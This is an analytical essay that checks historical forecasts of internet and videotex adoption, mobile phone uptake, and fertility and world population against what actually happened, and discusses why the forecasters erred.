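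The descriptions of the services hold up very well. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) reprints some of them, including a newspaper tailored to each reader, films on request, and a restaurant search that showed menus and prices and took reservations. One reader gave Baran "30 of 30", except perhaps for a service that let a boss dictate letters to a secretary at home. Another noticed that the users only consumed information and never produced any.

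The market forecast did much worse. Companies began selling such services around 1980, mostly as videotex, which sent text and simple graphics to a screen over a telephone line, cable or broadcast signal. *Videotex Systems and Services*, by Bloom, Hanson and colleagues at the US Commerce Department (1980), described viewers choosing from hundreds of "pages" on a television set with a decoder. According to Carey's *The Market for New Residential Services*, forecasts from the early 1980s put between 4 and 25 million American households on videotex by 1990. In December 1990 there were about a million subscribers, between 4 and 25 per cent of the number forecast. Even if each subscriber had paid $20 a month, the industry would have earned $240 million a year, about 1 per cent of Baran's $20 billion. His list included films, so the comparison isn't exact, but no reasonable adjustment would close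 that gap.

Sales forecasts were also too optimistic. In 1983 the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton expected electronic retailing to be worth $50 to $60 billion by the middle of the 1990s, according to Poynter (2003). Americans did not spend $70 billion a year online until almost twenty years later. Poynter calls the forecast "right idea; wrong decade", and it was only about seven years early. But online sales in 1995 were still well under $1 billion, so the forecast amount was more than fifty times too high. The forecast misjudged adoption, because the technology was already on sale. The newspaper company Knight Ridder spent six years and more than $50 million researching videotex, opened its Viewtron service in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986.

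According to American Journalism Review, nearly everyone in the early 1980s expected people to use videotex on a television, even though services for computer owners already existed. The planners also misjudged what people would use the services for. In *"Unorthodox" Videotex Applications* (1981), Maurer and Sebestyen wrote that the designers of videotex had thought of it mainly as a way to retrieve information. They argued that games, gambling, downloaded software and remote computing would strongly affect how widely it spread. France was the great exception to the failure of videotex. Its telephone company gave away the terminals, called Minitel, and several million were in use by 1990. In 1995, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT wrote that the experience of Minitel and the American service Prodigy had shown that email is the biggest use of a network. Most videotex companies treated users as readers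 and shoppers, although Licklider and Taylor had earlier treated them as people who wanted to communicate.

Some people in the videotex years also predicted social effects. Pew Research Center later credited them with foreseeing that people would form groups around shared interests and that ties with their traditional peers might weaken. They also expected communities with enough terminals to settle routine questions by electronic referendum, which hasn't become common.

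After these failures, Elton argued in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* that nobody could predict with any confidence whether demand would be enough to pay for a new network. The videotex record supports him, since a forecaster who had extended it from 1990 would have missed the Web. Goldstein (2011), reviewing Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* (2010), reports that forecasters seriously underestimated demand for the telephone, the video recorder and the Web, but that most forecasts overestimate success. This is the pattern to expect if people mostly remember the technologies that succeeded.

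### What the press predicted, 1993 to 1995

The study by Book and Frontani at Elon University covers the years when the public first heard about the Web. They catalogued 244 predictions, nominally from 1993 to 1995. They searched a news database for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast", and added older terms such as "information superhighway". Their main sources were the *New York Times* and the technology magazine *Wired*, along with *Time*, *Newsweek*, other newspapers and Negroponte's book *Being Digital*.

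They recorded who made each prediction, what it was about and which of Pool's four types it belonged to. When they tested whether different coders made the same choices, agreement was between 89 and 100 per cent. The predictions fell into nine themes:

- society
- the economy
- content
- security and privacy
- infrastructure
- hardware and software
- a smaller world
- schools
- the professions

The internet predictions were about uses rather than changes in society somewhat more often than Pool's telephone predictions were, but the difference was not significant. Most of the forecasters had a stake in the internet, and *Wired* was not a neutral source, so the collected predictions are probably more enthusiastic than expert opinion as a whole was at the time.

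Several entries also date from 1990 to 1992, before the stated period, and one date looks wrong. An entry from *Time*, dated October 1995, warns of a bubble in internet shares that might end in a crash. It also says the internet has held down inflation, which fits 1999 much better than 1995. A reader who accepted the 1995 date would conclude that forecasters saw the dot-com crash coming five years ahead.

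Book and Frontani decided not to grade the predictions because most were too loosely worded to measure. Negroponte, for example, predicted that people would send software agents to put together a personal newspaper. Some people did, but he had not said how many would. The decision not to grade was sensible, but Book and Frontani did not quite keep to it. They declared several sceptical journalists wrong and concluded that the successful predictions "far outweigh what is absent", which nobody can know without scoring the predictions.

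Some of the statements can be scored. The six below were among the easiest to check, so they are not a random sample.

**Vinton Cerf**, an engineer who helped design the internet, said in December 1994 that it would have 300 million users by the end of the decade. It had about 280 million at the end of 1999 and about 400 million a year later, so his forecast was almost exactly right. Two years before that forecast, he had predicted 100 million users in the United States, which was also right, and "tens of millions" abroad, which was too low.

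Negroponte guessed in 1995 that a billion people would be connected to the internet by 2000. About 400 million were, and the number didn't reach a billion until 2005.

The lyricist and internet activist John Perry Barlow wrote in 1994 that the internet was more than doubling every year. It had roughly 20 million users at the end of that year, and doubling for six more years would have brought it to 1.3 billion by the end of 2000. Negroponte's forecast of a billion was not much below this trend, while Cerf did better by expecting growth to slow. Bell was right that people who assumed linear growth would guess too low, but extending the exponential would have given a number three times too high.

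In 1995 the technology commentator **Dave Chalk** forecast the share of retail purchases that people would make online by the end of the decade. Book and Frontani's text gives the figure as 5 per cent and calls it deliberately low. Their appendix prints it as ". . .5%", which could mean 5 per cent after an omission or 0.5 per cent. In the United States the share was about 0.9 per cent in 2000 and did not reach 5 per cent until around 2012. Chalk's forecast was more than five times too high and about twelve years early if he said 5 per cent, but too low if he said 0.5 per cent.

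**Robert Samuelson**, a columnist, wrote in the *Washington Post* in December 1993 that the information superhighway might or might not transform society, but that any transformation was "many years, and perhaps decades, away". His forecast cannot be scored because he gave no probability and no date. Book and Frontani count him among the journalists who got it wrong, but it took until about 2000 for half of American adults to be online, and those seven years arguably fit his phrase "many years".

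**Tony Rutkowski**, head of the Internet Society, warned in 1994 that unwanted bulk messages would "destroy the Network" if they became widespread. By the late 2000s they made up most of the world's email, but the network survived, largely because filters kept most of them out of inboxes.

**Stewart Baker**, a lawyer who had worked for the National Security Agency, wrote in 1995 that foreign governments would look "quite unapologetically" for ways to control the internet once they understood its power. China began filtering it nationally within a few years, and many other governments followed. Baker correctly predicted both the controls and the reason for them, while others in the collection expected the internet to make borders meaningless.

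### The sceptics

The arguments of the 1990s internet sceptics were better than their conclusions, though people now quote the sceptics mainly to laugh at them. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been using networks for two decades, wrote in *Newsweek* in February 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no network would change how government works. He doubted online shopping because his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and because the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

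The comparison with the mall was probably true, but like the 1899 comparison of cars with bicycles, it described use at the time and was little guide to later use. The payment problem was also real, but engineers solved it within a few years. Stoll was plainly wrong about newspapers, but right about CD-ROMs and teachers. Salespeople mattered less than he thought, because customers could read each other's reviews. His complaint that the internet was full of unedited material, with no one to separate the reliable from the rest, has held up best.

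Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. One of his main reasons was that users paid a flat monthly fee however much they used it, so the companies carrying the traffic could not afford the capacity they needed. Serious failures did occur in 1996, including a 19-hour outage at America Online, but the internet as a whole kept going. In 1997 Metcalfe put his column in a blender and ate it in public. He was right that the finances were shaky. Investors never recovered the money they spent on much of the new capacity, and several of the companies that built it went bankrupt after 2000, though their cables stayed in the ground for others to use.

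The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. His reason was a flaw in Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between its users. With $n$ users, the number of possible pairs is

$$C = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

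so doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other. If each person wants to talk to only 100 others, however large the network is, the number of useful connections is at most $100n/2$, and doubling the users only doubles it.

He had a good point about the formula, but his forecast did not follow from it. A network whose value merely doubles when its users double is still worth joining, and people also used the internet to search, shop and read things that strangers had posted. The number of users grew from about 190 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005, or about 27 per cent a year, which was slower than the doubling of the mid-1990s but far from a halt. His comparison with the fax machine was also wrong, at least by the date he gave. American productivity grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2005 as in the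 two decades before, and economists credit much of the increase to information technology. Growth then fell back to roughly its old rate, so a forecast that the faster growth would last would also have been wrong.

Woudhuysen, a less famous sceptic, was more clearly wrong. *Before we rush to declare a new era* suggested that information superhighways might never reach more than 40 per cent of British households, about the share that then had CD players, because the population was ageing and incomes were unequal. The share of British homes with internet access passed 40 per cent in the early 2000s and is now well over 90 per cent. The forecast was wrong about the saturation level, because age and income delayed adoption but did not stop it.

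### What they foresaw and what they missed

People probably foresaw the internet's functions early, but not that the network would be open, that advertising would pay for so much of it, or that it would affect politics.

The claim about functions is mostly true. By 1971 Licklider, Taylor and Baran had between them described online shopping, search, films on demand, personalised news and communities of interest. The main gap in these forecasts was what ordinary people would write and make for each other. Licklider and Taylor expected users to contribute, but Baran's services and most videotex systems gave them little chance to. Even in the Elon collection, only one prediction is about chatting online, and the speaker doubted that online chat could replace meeting in person.

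Several people foresaw an open network. Anderson's *Why Predictions Matter* recounts that in the early 1980s Pool described the world's telecommunications network as a machine so large that "the full map of it no one knows". Pool expected interconnected computers to make it even freer, and regulators to object. The companies selling videotex missed this because they had bet on their own closed services. By the mid-1990s some forecasters were overestimating how open the network would be. The writer Daniel Max expected editors and censors to disappear. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape, said that no single company would control everything. No single company did, but a few came to dominate search, social networking and online advertising. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, had come closer in 1993 with his worst case, in which huge corporations decided what people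 saw and encouraged "mindless consumption".

The claim about advertising holds up best. Book and Frontani found very little about it in their collection, and the people who did mention it mostly feared it as a nuisance that could ruin the network. The technology analyst Esther Dyson came closest, predicting in 1995 that creators would give their work away to attract attention and then charge for related services. But her creators would be advertising their own services, while Google and Facebook became rich by selling their users' attention to other businesses. It is surprising that forecasters missed this, because newspapers and broadcasters had depended on advertising for generations, and anyone who had asked how earlier media made money could have guessed that internet companies would do the same.

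Forecasters predicted mostly good political effects. In 1991 a newspaper editorial predicted "a much higher level of participatory democracy", and in 1994 the financier George Soros expected the internet to help break down divisions within countries. Baker's warning about governments was an exception, as was the forecaster Paul Saffo's warning in 1995 that the Web would give us community "with a vengeance" and that we might not want it. Saffo had also written in 1993 that people would stop trusting video. He expected them to trust text instead, which was a poor guess. Nothing in the collection describes political campaigns using the internet to spread false stories.

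Forecasters missed some developments that were only one step beyond their own predictions. They expected people to send email and buy goods online, yet Book and Frontani found no one who predicted the financial crisis of the US Postal Service or the boom in parcel delivery.

Most of the errors were about how many people would use the technology, how soon they would use it, or what effects it would have. Few were about when it would work. Forecasters before 1990 usually expected too many users too soon, while those of the 1990s sometimes overestimated adoption and sometimes underestimated it.

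| Kind of claim | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Experimental networks in two years or more (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) | ARPANET running by 1969 to 1971 | Little or none |
| Adoption | Home services worth $20 billion a year (Baran, survey of 1970) | Probably a few hundred million dollars in 1990 | Far too high |
| Adoption | 4 to 25 million US videotex households by 1990 (early 1980s) | About 1 million | 4 to 25 times too high |
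| Adoption | $50 to $60 billion of electronic retailing by the mid-1990s (Booz Allen, 1983) | Reached in the early 2000s | About 7 years early |
| Adoption | 300 million users by the end of the decade (Cerf, 1994) | About 280 million | Almost none |
| Adoption | A billion users by 2000 (Negroponte, 1995) | About 400 million; a billion in 2005 | 5 years early |
| Adoption | British households may never pass 40 per cent (Woudhuysen) | Well over 90 per cent | Saturation level far too low |
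| Second-order | Linked records will raise a conflict over privacy (Pool, 1968) | They did | None |
| Second-order | Electronic referenda on routine questions (videotex era) | Still rare | Effect did not come |
| Second-order | Widespread spam will destroy the network (Rutkowski, 1994) | Spam spread and the network survived | Effect did not come |
| Second-order | Governments will try to control the internet (Baker, 1995) | Many did | None |
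| Second-order | Economic effect no greater than the fax machine's by about 2005 (Krugman, 1998) | Faster productivity growth from 1995 to 2005 | Too low |
| Second-order | Almost no forecast of a parcel boom or of advertising as the main source of income | Both happened | Omission |

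## Forecasts of mobile phones

In about 1980, somebody forecast that 900,000 Americans would subscribe to cellular telephone service by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, so the forecast missed by far more than any of the internet forecasts did. People often cite it to show that experts underrate new technology, but its authorship is uncertain and it is not typical. Most of the best-known forecasts made after the service went on sale in 1983 were too low by a factor of two or three, and some forecasts of mobile data and satellite phones were far too high.

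### Where the 900,000 came from

American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) attributes the forecast of 900,000 cell-phone users in 2000 to McKinsey & Company, consultants whom AT&T hired in 1980. AT&T then ran most of the American telephone system, and its engineers had invented cellular service. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* instead traces the number to projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves. Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, found it there in 1981. Both accounts could be true, since AT&T could have used McKinsey's number in its filing. Neither quotes the original document or explains how anyone arrived at the number.

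Some later versions say that McKinsey was forecasting the world market, including one that *The Economist* printed in 1999 and *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, in the newsletter So What?. The world had about 740 million subscribers in 2000, so such a forecast would have been about 800 times too low. Another later version, WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, adds that the projection dismissed the technology as not worth pursuing. A forecast of 900,000 American subscribers probably existed by 1981 and probably came from AT&T or a firm working for it. The evidence that McKinsey wrote it is weaker because it comes from accounts written long afterwards.

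The newsletter and WatersTechnology also report that the forecast persuaded AT&T to leave the business, but this is doubtful. Shortly before the first commercial network opened in Chicago in October 1983, Time reported that AT&T expected to build systems in 35 cities and sign up 1.5 million customers by 1990. The older forecast was 900,000 for the whole market by 2000. Unless the 1.5 million was sales talk, AT&T was no longer relying on that forecast. It gave its cellular licences to its former regional companies in 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke it up. A low opinion of the market may explain why it didn't fight to keep them. AT&T returned to the business a decade later by buying McCaw's company for about $12 billion.

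McCaw saw the same forecast and decided to buy licences, which cost about $4.50 for each person living in the area they covered. If 900,000 subscribers were split equally between the two operators the FCC allowed in each area, that was about $2,300 per eventual subscriber, or two years of bills at 1987 rates. McCaw convinced bankers, partly with AT&T's own data, that the licences were worth far more. In 1989 his company paid $350 a person for licences in New York, Los Angeles and other big cities. The forecast was far too low, but still high enough to justify buying at the early price.

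### The size of the miss

CTIA (2009), the American wireless industry's trade association, has surveyed operators since 1985. Its subscriber counts for 2001 and 2002 are within about 1 per cent of those in the FCC's *Eighth Annual CMRS Competition Report* (2003).

| End of year | US subscribers | Growth per year since the previous row | Average monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.2 million | | $97 |
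| 1993 | 16.0 million | 53% | $61 |
| 1998 | 69.2 million | 34% | $39 |
| 2000 | 109.5 million | 26% | $45 |

The actual number of subscribers in 2000 was about 120 times the forecast, a difference of 2.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. There were 883,778 subscribers in June 1987, so the total must have passed the forecast figure of 900,000 within weeks, less than four years after the launch. The forecast therefore put this milestone 13 years too late.

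In 1980 Americans had about 120,000 mobile phones, all on older systems. Reaching 900,000 by 2000 would have required growth of about 11 per cent a year, which may have seemed reasonable for an expensive service. The actual growth was about 41 per cent a year.

The 120,000 was itself a poor starting point, because the number of phones in use depended on how many channels the FCC had allowed and was a poor guide to how many people wanted one. The older systems covered a whole city from one powerful transmitter, so each channel could carry only one call at a time for miles around. New York had 12 channels and 700 customers, and some people had been waiting ten years for a phone. At least 25,000 people were on waiting lists across the country.

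### Other forecasts of the number of users

Motorola, which built the first hand-held cellular phone, also made a projection for 2000. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* reproduces it from a trade magazine of November 1980. The projection totals 207,399 phones in ten major American markets, but it is unclear whether that means subscribers, sales in 2000 or all sales up to then. Time compares this with the 109 million users in the whole country and calls the difference 400-fold, though it is actually about 525-fold. Neither ratio is a fair measure of the forecast's accuracy, because the projection covered only ten markets. If Motorola was counting subscribers, and those markets had a quarter of the country's users, its forecast was about 130 times too low. The forecast of 900,000 may therefore have reflected what much of the industry believed in 1980.

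*Mobile phones* (Leinster, 1984), published in *Fortune* in August 1984, described the new industry as "phones in cars". American Heritage lists the article among failed forecasts, saying it predicted a million users by the end of 1989, when there were 3.5 million. But in the copy posted by a forum user called tranced, the article forecasts nearly a million by 1990 "even on the unlikely assumption" that the cost of subscribing did not fall. Leinster's figure was therefore a minimum, and the cost did fall.

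American Heritage also has forecasts from 1990 and 1994, by the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette and the consultants Herschel Shosteck Associates. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn’t* (1999) adds a 1993 forecast by analysts.

| Forecast | Made in | For | Predicted | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast | Total reached the forecast in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
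| AT&T or McKinsey | about 1980 | 2000 | 0.9 million | 109 million | 120 | 1987 |
| *Fortune* (a minimum) | 1984 | end of 1989 | 1 million | 3.5 million | 3.5 | 1987 |
| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette | 1990 | 2000 | 56 to 67 million | 109 million | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1998 |
| Analysts | 1993 | 1997 | 25 million | 55 million | 2.2 | 1995 |
| Herschel Shosteck | 1994 | 2004 | 60 to 90 million | 182 million | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1998 to 2000 |

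The error shrank greatly once people could buy the service and forecasters could count customers. The 1993 forecast of 25 million subscribers by 1997 was still surprisingly bad for a horizon of four years. Subscriptions grew by 45 per cent in 1993, but the forecast required growth of only 12 to 16 per cent a year from then on, so the analysts expected growth to slow sharply almost at once. Continued growth of 45 per cent would have produced 71 million subscribers by the end of 1997, which was too high but much closer to the actual number than the analysts' forecast.

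These forecasts are also a biased sample, because the two magazines chose them to show how badly people had underestimated the industry. Less famous forecasts were more accurate. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported in March that revenue from cellular service should top $4.4 billion that year, and CTIA's figures add up to $4.55 billion. In the early 1990s AT&T surveyed more than a thousand households and business users about pocket phones, and estimated that over half of American households would be interested once such services had been widely available for ten years. By 2000, 40 per cent of consumers had a cell phone, and by 2008 more than 80 per cent of Americans did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text*.

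Operators were often too cautious as well. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that about 15,000 people in Los Angeles signed up within six months of service beginning in 1984, nearly twice the initial estimates. McCaw had borrowed billions of dollars based on its expectations, and a former executive of the company told Gregson (2001), in *McCaw's mark*, that even those expectations had proved conservative.

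Telecom Australia, the state telephone company, also underestimated the demand for mobile phones, although it started later and could learn from the Americans. It opened its network in February 1987, and each time its managers reviewed the business plan, growth had exceeded their forecast. It had 291,000 customers by June 1991. The managers also overestimated how fast they could build the network. They had planned to cover 90 per cent of the population by 1990 but had reached only 77 per cent by mid-1991.

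### What the forecasters took for granted

American Heritage attributes the low forecasts mainly to a belief that ordinary people would not need a mobile phone and could not afford one. That belief was roughly true of the phones on sale in 1983. The forecasters went wrong by assuming that the phones, their price and the supply of radio channels would stay much the same.

In the 1980s, a mobile phone was usually a car phone. Richard Frenkiel, an engineer who helped design AT&T's first cellular system, recalls in *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* that people rang a car as they rang a house, expecting to find someone there. A pocket phone belongs to a person, so nearly every adult is a possible customer, including those without a car. The idea of a pocket phone was not new when car phones were sold. Snopes confirms in *Is This Cellphone Prediction from 1953 Real?* that the president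 of a telephone company predicted in 1953 that individuals would carry their phones with them. But the first hand-held model weighed two and a half pounds and cost $3,995, and it took years of progress in computer chips to make one that fitted comfortably in a pocket.

Martin Cooper, who led the work on Motorola's hand-held phone, correctly predicted that most cellular phones would become portable, but his date was too early and he later misremembered when it happened. He told RCR Wireless that he had predicted more than half would be portable within five years of the launch, and that it "happened a lot sooner". In 1988, five years after the launch, the accountants Coopers & Lybrand found that phones installed in vehicles still made up three-quarters of the American market, bulky models with a battery pack another 20 per cent, and true portables only 5 per cent.

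Prices fell quickly. Stars and Stripes reported that the average car or mobile phone cost about $400 with installation in 1990, down from about $2,000 six years earlier. According to FCC figures in RCR Wireless, the price per minute of calls also fell by 64 per cent between 1993 and 2000, to 21 cents, while the average customer's use rose by 82 per cent. Because of this heavier use, monthly bills rose slightly after 1998 even though calls were getting cheaper. Leinster had considered both main uncertainties in 1984. Yuan and Pressman (2020), in *When cell phones were a “hot new industry”*, quote his warnings that prices might not fall fast enough, and that the service might become so popular that overloaded networks drove customers away.

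Stars and Stripes described the cellular customers of 1989 as mainly doctors, lawyers, executives and other professionals. Vanston and Rogers explain that operators sold cellular as a premium service because they had eager customers, limited capacity, only one competitor each and expensive networks to pay for. By 1996 consumers were the fastest-growing part of the market. A columnist in RCR Wireless (1996) admitted that he had once thought everyone who wanted a cellular phone already had one, but that even his grandparents now carried one.

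Radio channels were scarce partly because forecasts of demand were low. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with a weak transmitter, so that distant areas can use the same channels at the same time. AT&T's engineers had outlined the idea in 1947, but the FCC was reluctant to reserve channels for a service that seemed likely to benefit only a wealthy few. The shortage of channels kept the service expensive, and its small number of customers then seemed to confirm that demand was low.

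One opponent, FCC commissioner Robert E. Lee, came closer to the truth than the consultants did. When the FCC reconsidered the matter in 1968, he worried that every family might one day believe its car had to have a phone, and called this "frivolously using spectrum". In 1984, when only 14 systems were running, the FCC asked the industry to justify more channels. According to the Wireless History Foundation, one executive compared this to asking a baby what size tuxedo it would need as an adult. Digital phones later allowed about three times as many calls on the same channels, and in the 1990s the FCC opened a new band to as many as six operators in each area.

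Simpler ways of paying also brought in customers. In 1998 AT&T's wireless company introduced a flat rate with no extra charges for long distance or for calls made away from home. Its subscribers increased by more than half, but it had added only 6 per cent more towers, so its network became congested. Prepaid plans, which let people pay for calls in advance, opened the market to those who could not pass a credit check or commit to a monthly bill.

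### Poor countries

Prepaid phones mattered most where few people had bank accounts or steady incomes. Africa had about two mobile subscriptions per hundred people in 2000 and more than forty by 2010, and most of the new users had never had a landline at home. By 2005 poorer countries had over half of the world's mobile subscriptions. American Heritage observed that cell phones had made landlines almost unnecessary in such places. It also expected the world total to exceed two billion in 2007, but the total passed two billion in 2005 and three billion by the end of 2007.

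It is hard to show that anyone forecast that most adults would have a phone of their own. In the mid-1980s an international commission under the British diplomat Donald Maitland proposed bringing nearly everyone within easy reach of a telephone early in the next century. That was a goal rather than a prediction, and public telephones could meet it. The founders of Grameenphone, which opened in Bangladesh in 1997, came closer by betting that poor villagers would pay for calls. But they expected many villagers to share a phone, so village women bought handsets on credit and sold calls to their neighbours.

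The American forecasts did not cover poor countries, so they are not evidence that experts got those countries wrong. Experts mostly left poor countries out of their forecasts, as they did internet advertising.

### Forecasts that were too high

By 2000 it was clear that people wanted mobile phones, and the industry began to overestimate what they would do with them. In early 2001 the investment bank C.E. Unterberg, Towbin projected that the number of people using data on wireless phones would grow from about 30 million in 2000 to 600 million within five years, according to Hill, in *Waiting for the wireless data ‘hockey stick’*. The forecast was too low if text messages count as data, since well over a billion people had phones that could send them. But the bank seems to have meant using the internet on a phone, and by that measure the forecast was too high. Even in 2008 only about 11 per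 cent of North American adults used the internet on their phones at least once a month. The world did not have 600 million mobile broadband subscriptions until about 2009, so the forecast was roughly three or four years early.

The bank also expected the number of handheld computers in use to rise from 11 million to 150 million. Separate handheld computers never reached that number, because phones took over their functions.

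Operators staked far more money on similar expectations. In 2000 they paid the British government about £22.5 billion and the German government about €50 billion for licences to run third-generation (3G) networks, which would carry the internet faster. Frenkiel wrote around then that the channels for a new system could cost as much as the system itself, and blamed "euphoric optimism". Customers took up 3G more slowly than the operators had hoped, and several companies wrote off much of what they had paid. In the United States, AT&T's wireless company postponed its 3G launch to the end of 2004 and cut it from 13 cities to four. Licence prices are only indirect evidence of what operators forecast, though, because an operator without a licence also risked losing its existing customers.

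The largest overestimate came from Iridium, a satellite telephone company that Motorola founded. It spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites that could connect a call from almost anywhere on Earth. Service began in November 1998. Handsets cost about $3,000, and calls cost several dollars a minute. The company had planned on roughly half a million customers by the end of 1999, but it had only about 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy that August. New owners bought the satellites for a tiny fraction of their cost, and the business reached half a million customers in about 2011.

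Iridium's planners and the 1980 forecasters who predicted 900,000 made seemingly opposite mistakes for much the same reason. Both underestimated how far ordinary cellular networks would spread and how cheap they would become. Iridium's engineers conceived the system in the late 1980s, when cellular coverage was patchy and a phone from one country often did not work in another. If that had lasted, a satellite phone would have had many more customers.

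### The main errors

Forecasters made their largest errors about adoption, and nearly all their adoption forecasts for the ordinary mobile phone were too low. People had described the device decades before it went on sale. Forecasts of when it would go on sale were moderately wrong, mainly because of regulation. In 1973 *Popular Science* wrote that New York could have a Motorola network by 1976 if the FCC approved, but approval took years longer. By 1980 an FCC official expected a further delay of four years, about six months longer than the actual delay.

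Forecasts of new services on the phone were more often too high, at least around 2000, but they look more accurate now. Mobile data arrived a few years late and then grew far beyond 600 million users. Short-term sales forecasts could be too high or too low. Some American operators fell short of their own projections for the last quarter of 2000, as TWICE reported, even though the industry added more customers that year than ever before.

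Very few of these forecasts were about social effects. The 1980 trade article that printed Motorola's projection discussed whether thieves would break into cars to steal the phones. Leinster imagined phones that received stock prices and sales orders from computers, though he thought people might want the results on paper. Neither article discussed how everyone being reachable at any hour would change friendships or family life, or whether phones would affect birth rates. Forecasters who expected only professionals to own a mobile phone had little reason to consider such effects.

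## Forecasts of fertility decline

In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) gives the actual figure as 6.06 billion, so the forecast was only 3.6 per cent too high after 42 years. No forecast of internet or mobile phone use came close to that accuracy over such a long period. Yet demographers failed to foresee the baby boom or how abruptly it would end, and for decades they expected birth rates to stop falling at levels that many countries have since gone well below. They could be wrong about births and still forecast the total accurately because most people alive in any year are still alive thirty years later, while the number of births can change a great deal in five.

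### How a population projection works

Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, describes the UN's method, which most demographers share. The forecaster starts with the number of men and women in each five-year age group, subtracts the deaths expected over the next five years, adds or subtracts migrants, and moves the survivors up one group. For women aged $x$ at time $t$, this is

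$$W_{x+5}(t+5) = s_x W_x(t) + m_x$$

where $s_x$ is the share who survive and $m_x$ is net migration. The babies born in those five years form the new youngest group:

$$B = 5 \sum_x f_x \overline{W}_x$$

Here $f_x$ is the yearly number of births per woman in each age group and $\overline{W}_x$ is the average number of women in that group over the period. The forecaster then repeats the calculation for each following five-year period. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the error comes from the starting numbers and from the assumed rates of birth, death and migration.

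An error in the birth rate has little effect on a population forecast at first, but it compounds later. Suppose a forecaster expects 2.1 births per woman and women have 1.4. In the first generation, births are a third below the forecast, because the number of mothers is as expected. In the next generation there are also a third fewer mothers than expected, so births are 56 per cent below the forecast. A generation later they are 70 per cent below. The National Research Council found very little compounding in the first 25 years or so. Errors about deaths among old people do not compound in this way, because old people will have no more children.

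The Council found that migration explained at least as much of the error in forecasts for single countries as fertility did, and that fertility explained three to four times as much as mortality. As forecasts got longer, the effect of fertility grew, while the effect of migration stayed about the same. A forecast for the whole world doesn't need to account for migration.

### From depopulation to the population bomb

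In the 1930s many experts feared that the populations of Western countries would shrink. The economist John Maynard Keynes told the Eugenics Society in 1937 that Britain would very soon have a stationary or shrinking population, and that he was surer of this than of almost anything else about the social or economic future. Britain had about 47 million people then and has about 69 million now. President Hoover's Research Committee on Social Trends expected in 1933 that the United States would reach between 145 and 190 million people during the century, probably nearer the lower figure. The US population passed 190 million in the early 1960s and was 281 million in 2000.

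In 1935 the statistician Enid Charles calculated that England and Wales would have fewer than 5 million people a century later if birth and death rates kept falling as they had been. With nine years to go, they have about 62 million. It would be unfair to score her calculation as a plain forecast, because it was conditional and she made others with different assumptions. But it shows that extending a trend for a hundred years can produce an extreme result.

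These forecasters extended a real decline that then reversed. The American fertility rate was a little over 2 in the mid-1930s, rose to about 3.7 in 1957 and fell to about 1.7 by 1976. The error would have mattered to anyone who had planned schools or houses around the forecast, even if it is counted as a timing error of about forty years, because the United States had some 70 per cent more people by 1976 than in 1933.

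Within a generation, the fear had reversed to one of overpopulation. According to the National Research Council, world population growth peaked in the late 1960s at just over 2 per cent a year. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. His forecast combined a claim about population growth with a claim about its effects, and his error was mostly in the second. At 2 per cent a year, the population would have doubled from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion by 2003. The actual figure was about 6.4 billion, so extending the trend gave a number about a tenth too high. The famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, and food production grew faster than population.

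*Replacement Fertility* (2024) treats the failure of the 1960s famine forecasts as a useful caution for anyone who now predicts disaster from too few births, though not as proof that the new predictions are wrong. It also points out that both fears rest on the premise that nothing holds fertility at replacement level. The pessimists of the 1960s therefore expected fertility to stay too high, while people who fear depopulation expect it to stay too low. The premise may well be right, even though the famine forecasts built on it were wrong.

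### How country errors cancelled

Like the 1958 forecast, most forecasts of the world's population in 2000 were close. According to the Council's evaluation, which Bulatao summarises in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, 11 world forecasts made since 1957 missed the 2000 total by 2.6 per cent on average. Ten came within 4 per cent, and the other, the UN's 1968 forecast, was 7 per cent too high. The UN has since raised its estimate of the 2000 population to about 6.17 billion, which cuts the error of the 1958 forecast to less than 2 per cent.

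Bulatao reports that, over 5 to 15 years, the average error of forecasts for single countries was seven or eight times that of the world forecasts. The difference arises mostly because countries' errors partly cancel out in the world total. If two countries were forecast to have 110 million and 92 million people and each turned out to have 100 million, the forecasts would be wrong by 10 and 8 per cent, but the combined forecast of 202 million would be wrong by only 1 per cent. In a typical world forecast, six countries accounted for about half of the absolute error, three with forecasts that were too high and three with forecasts that were too low.

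Errors also cancelled within countries. In 41 per cent of the country projections that Bulatao studied, forecasters expected both too many births and too many deaths, probably because development was reducing both faster than they thought. When he added up the separate errors without letting them offset each other, the typical projection was 13 per cent off, compared with 7 per cent for the population totals. The totals therefore made forecasters' understanding of births and deaths look better than it was.

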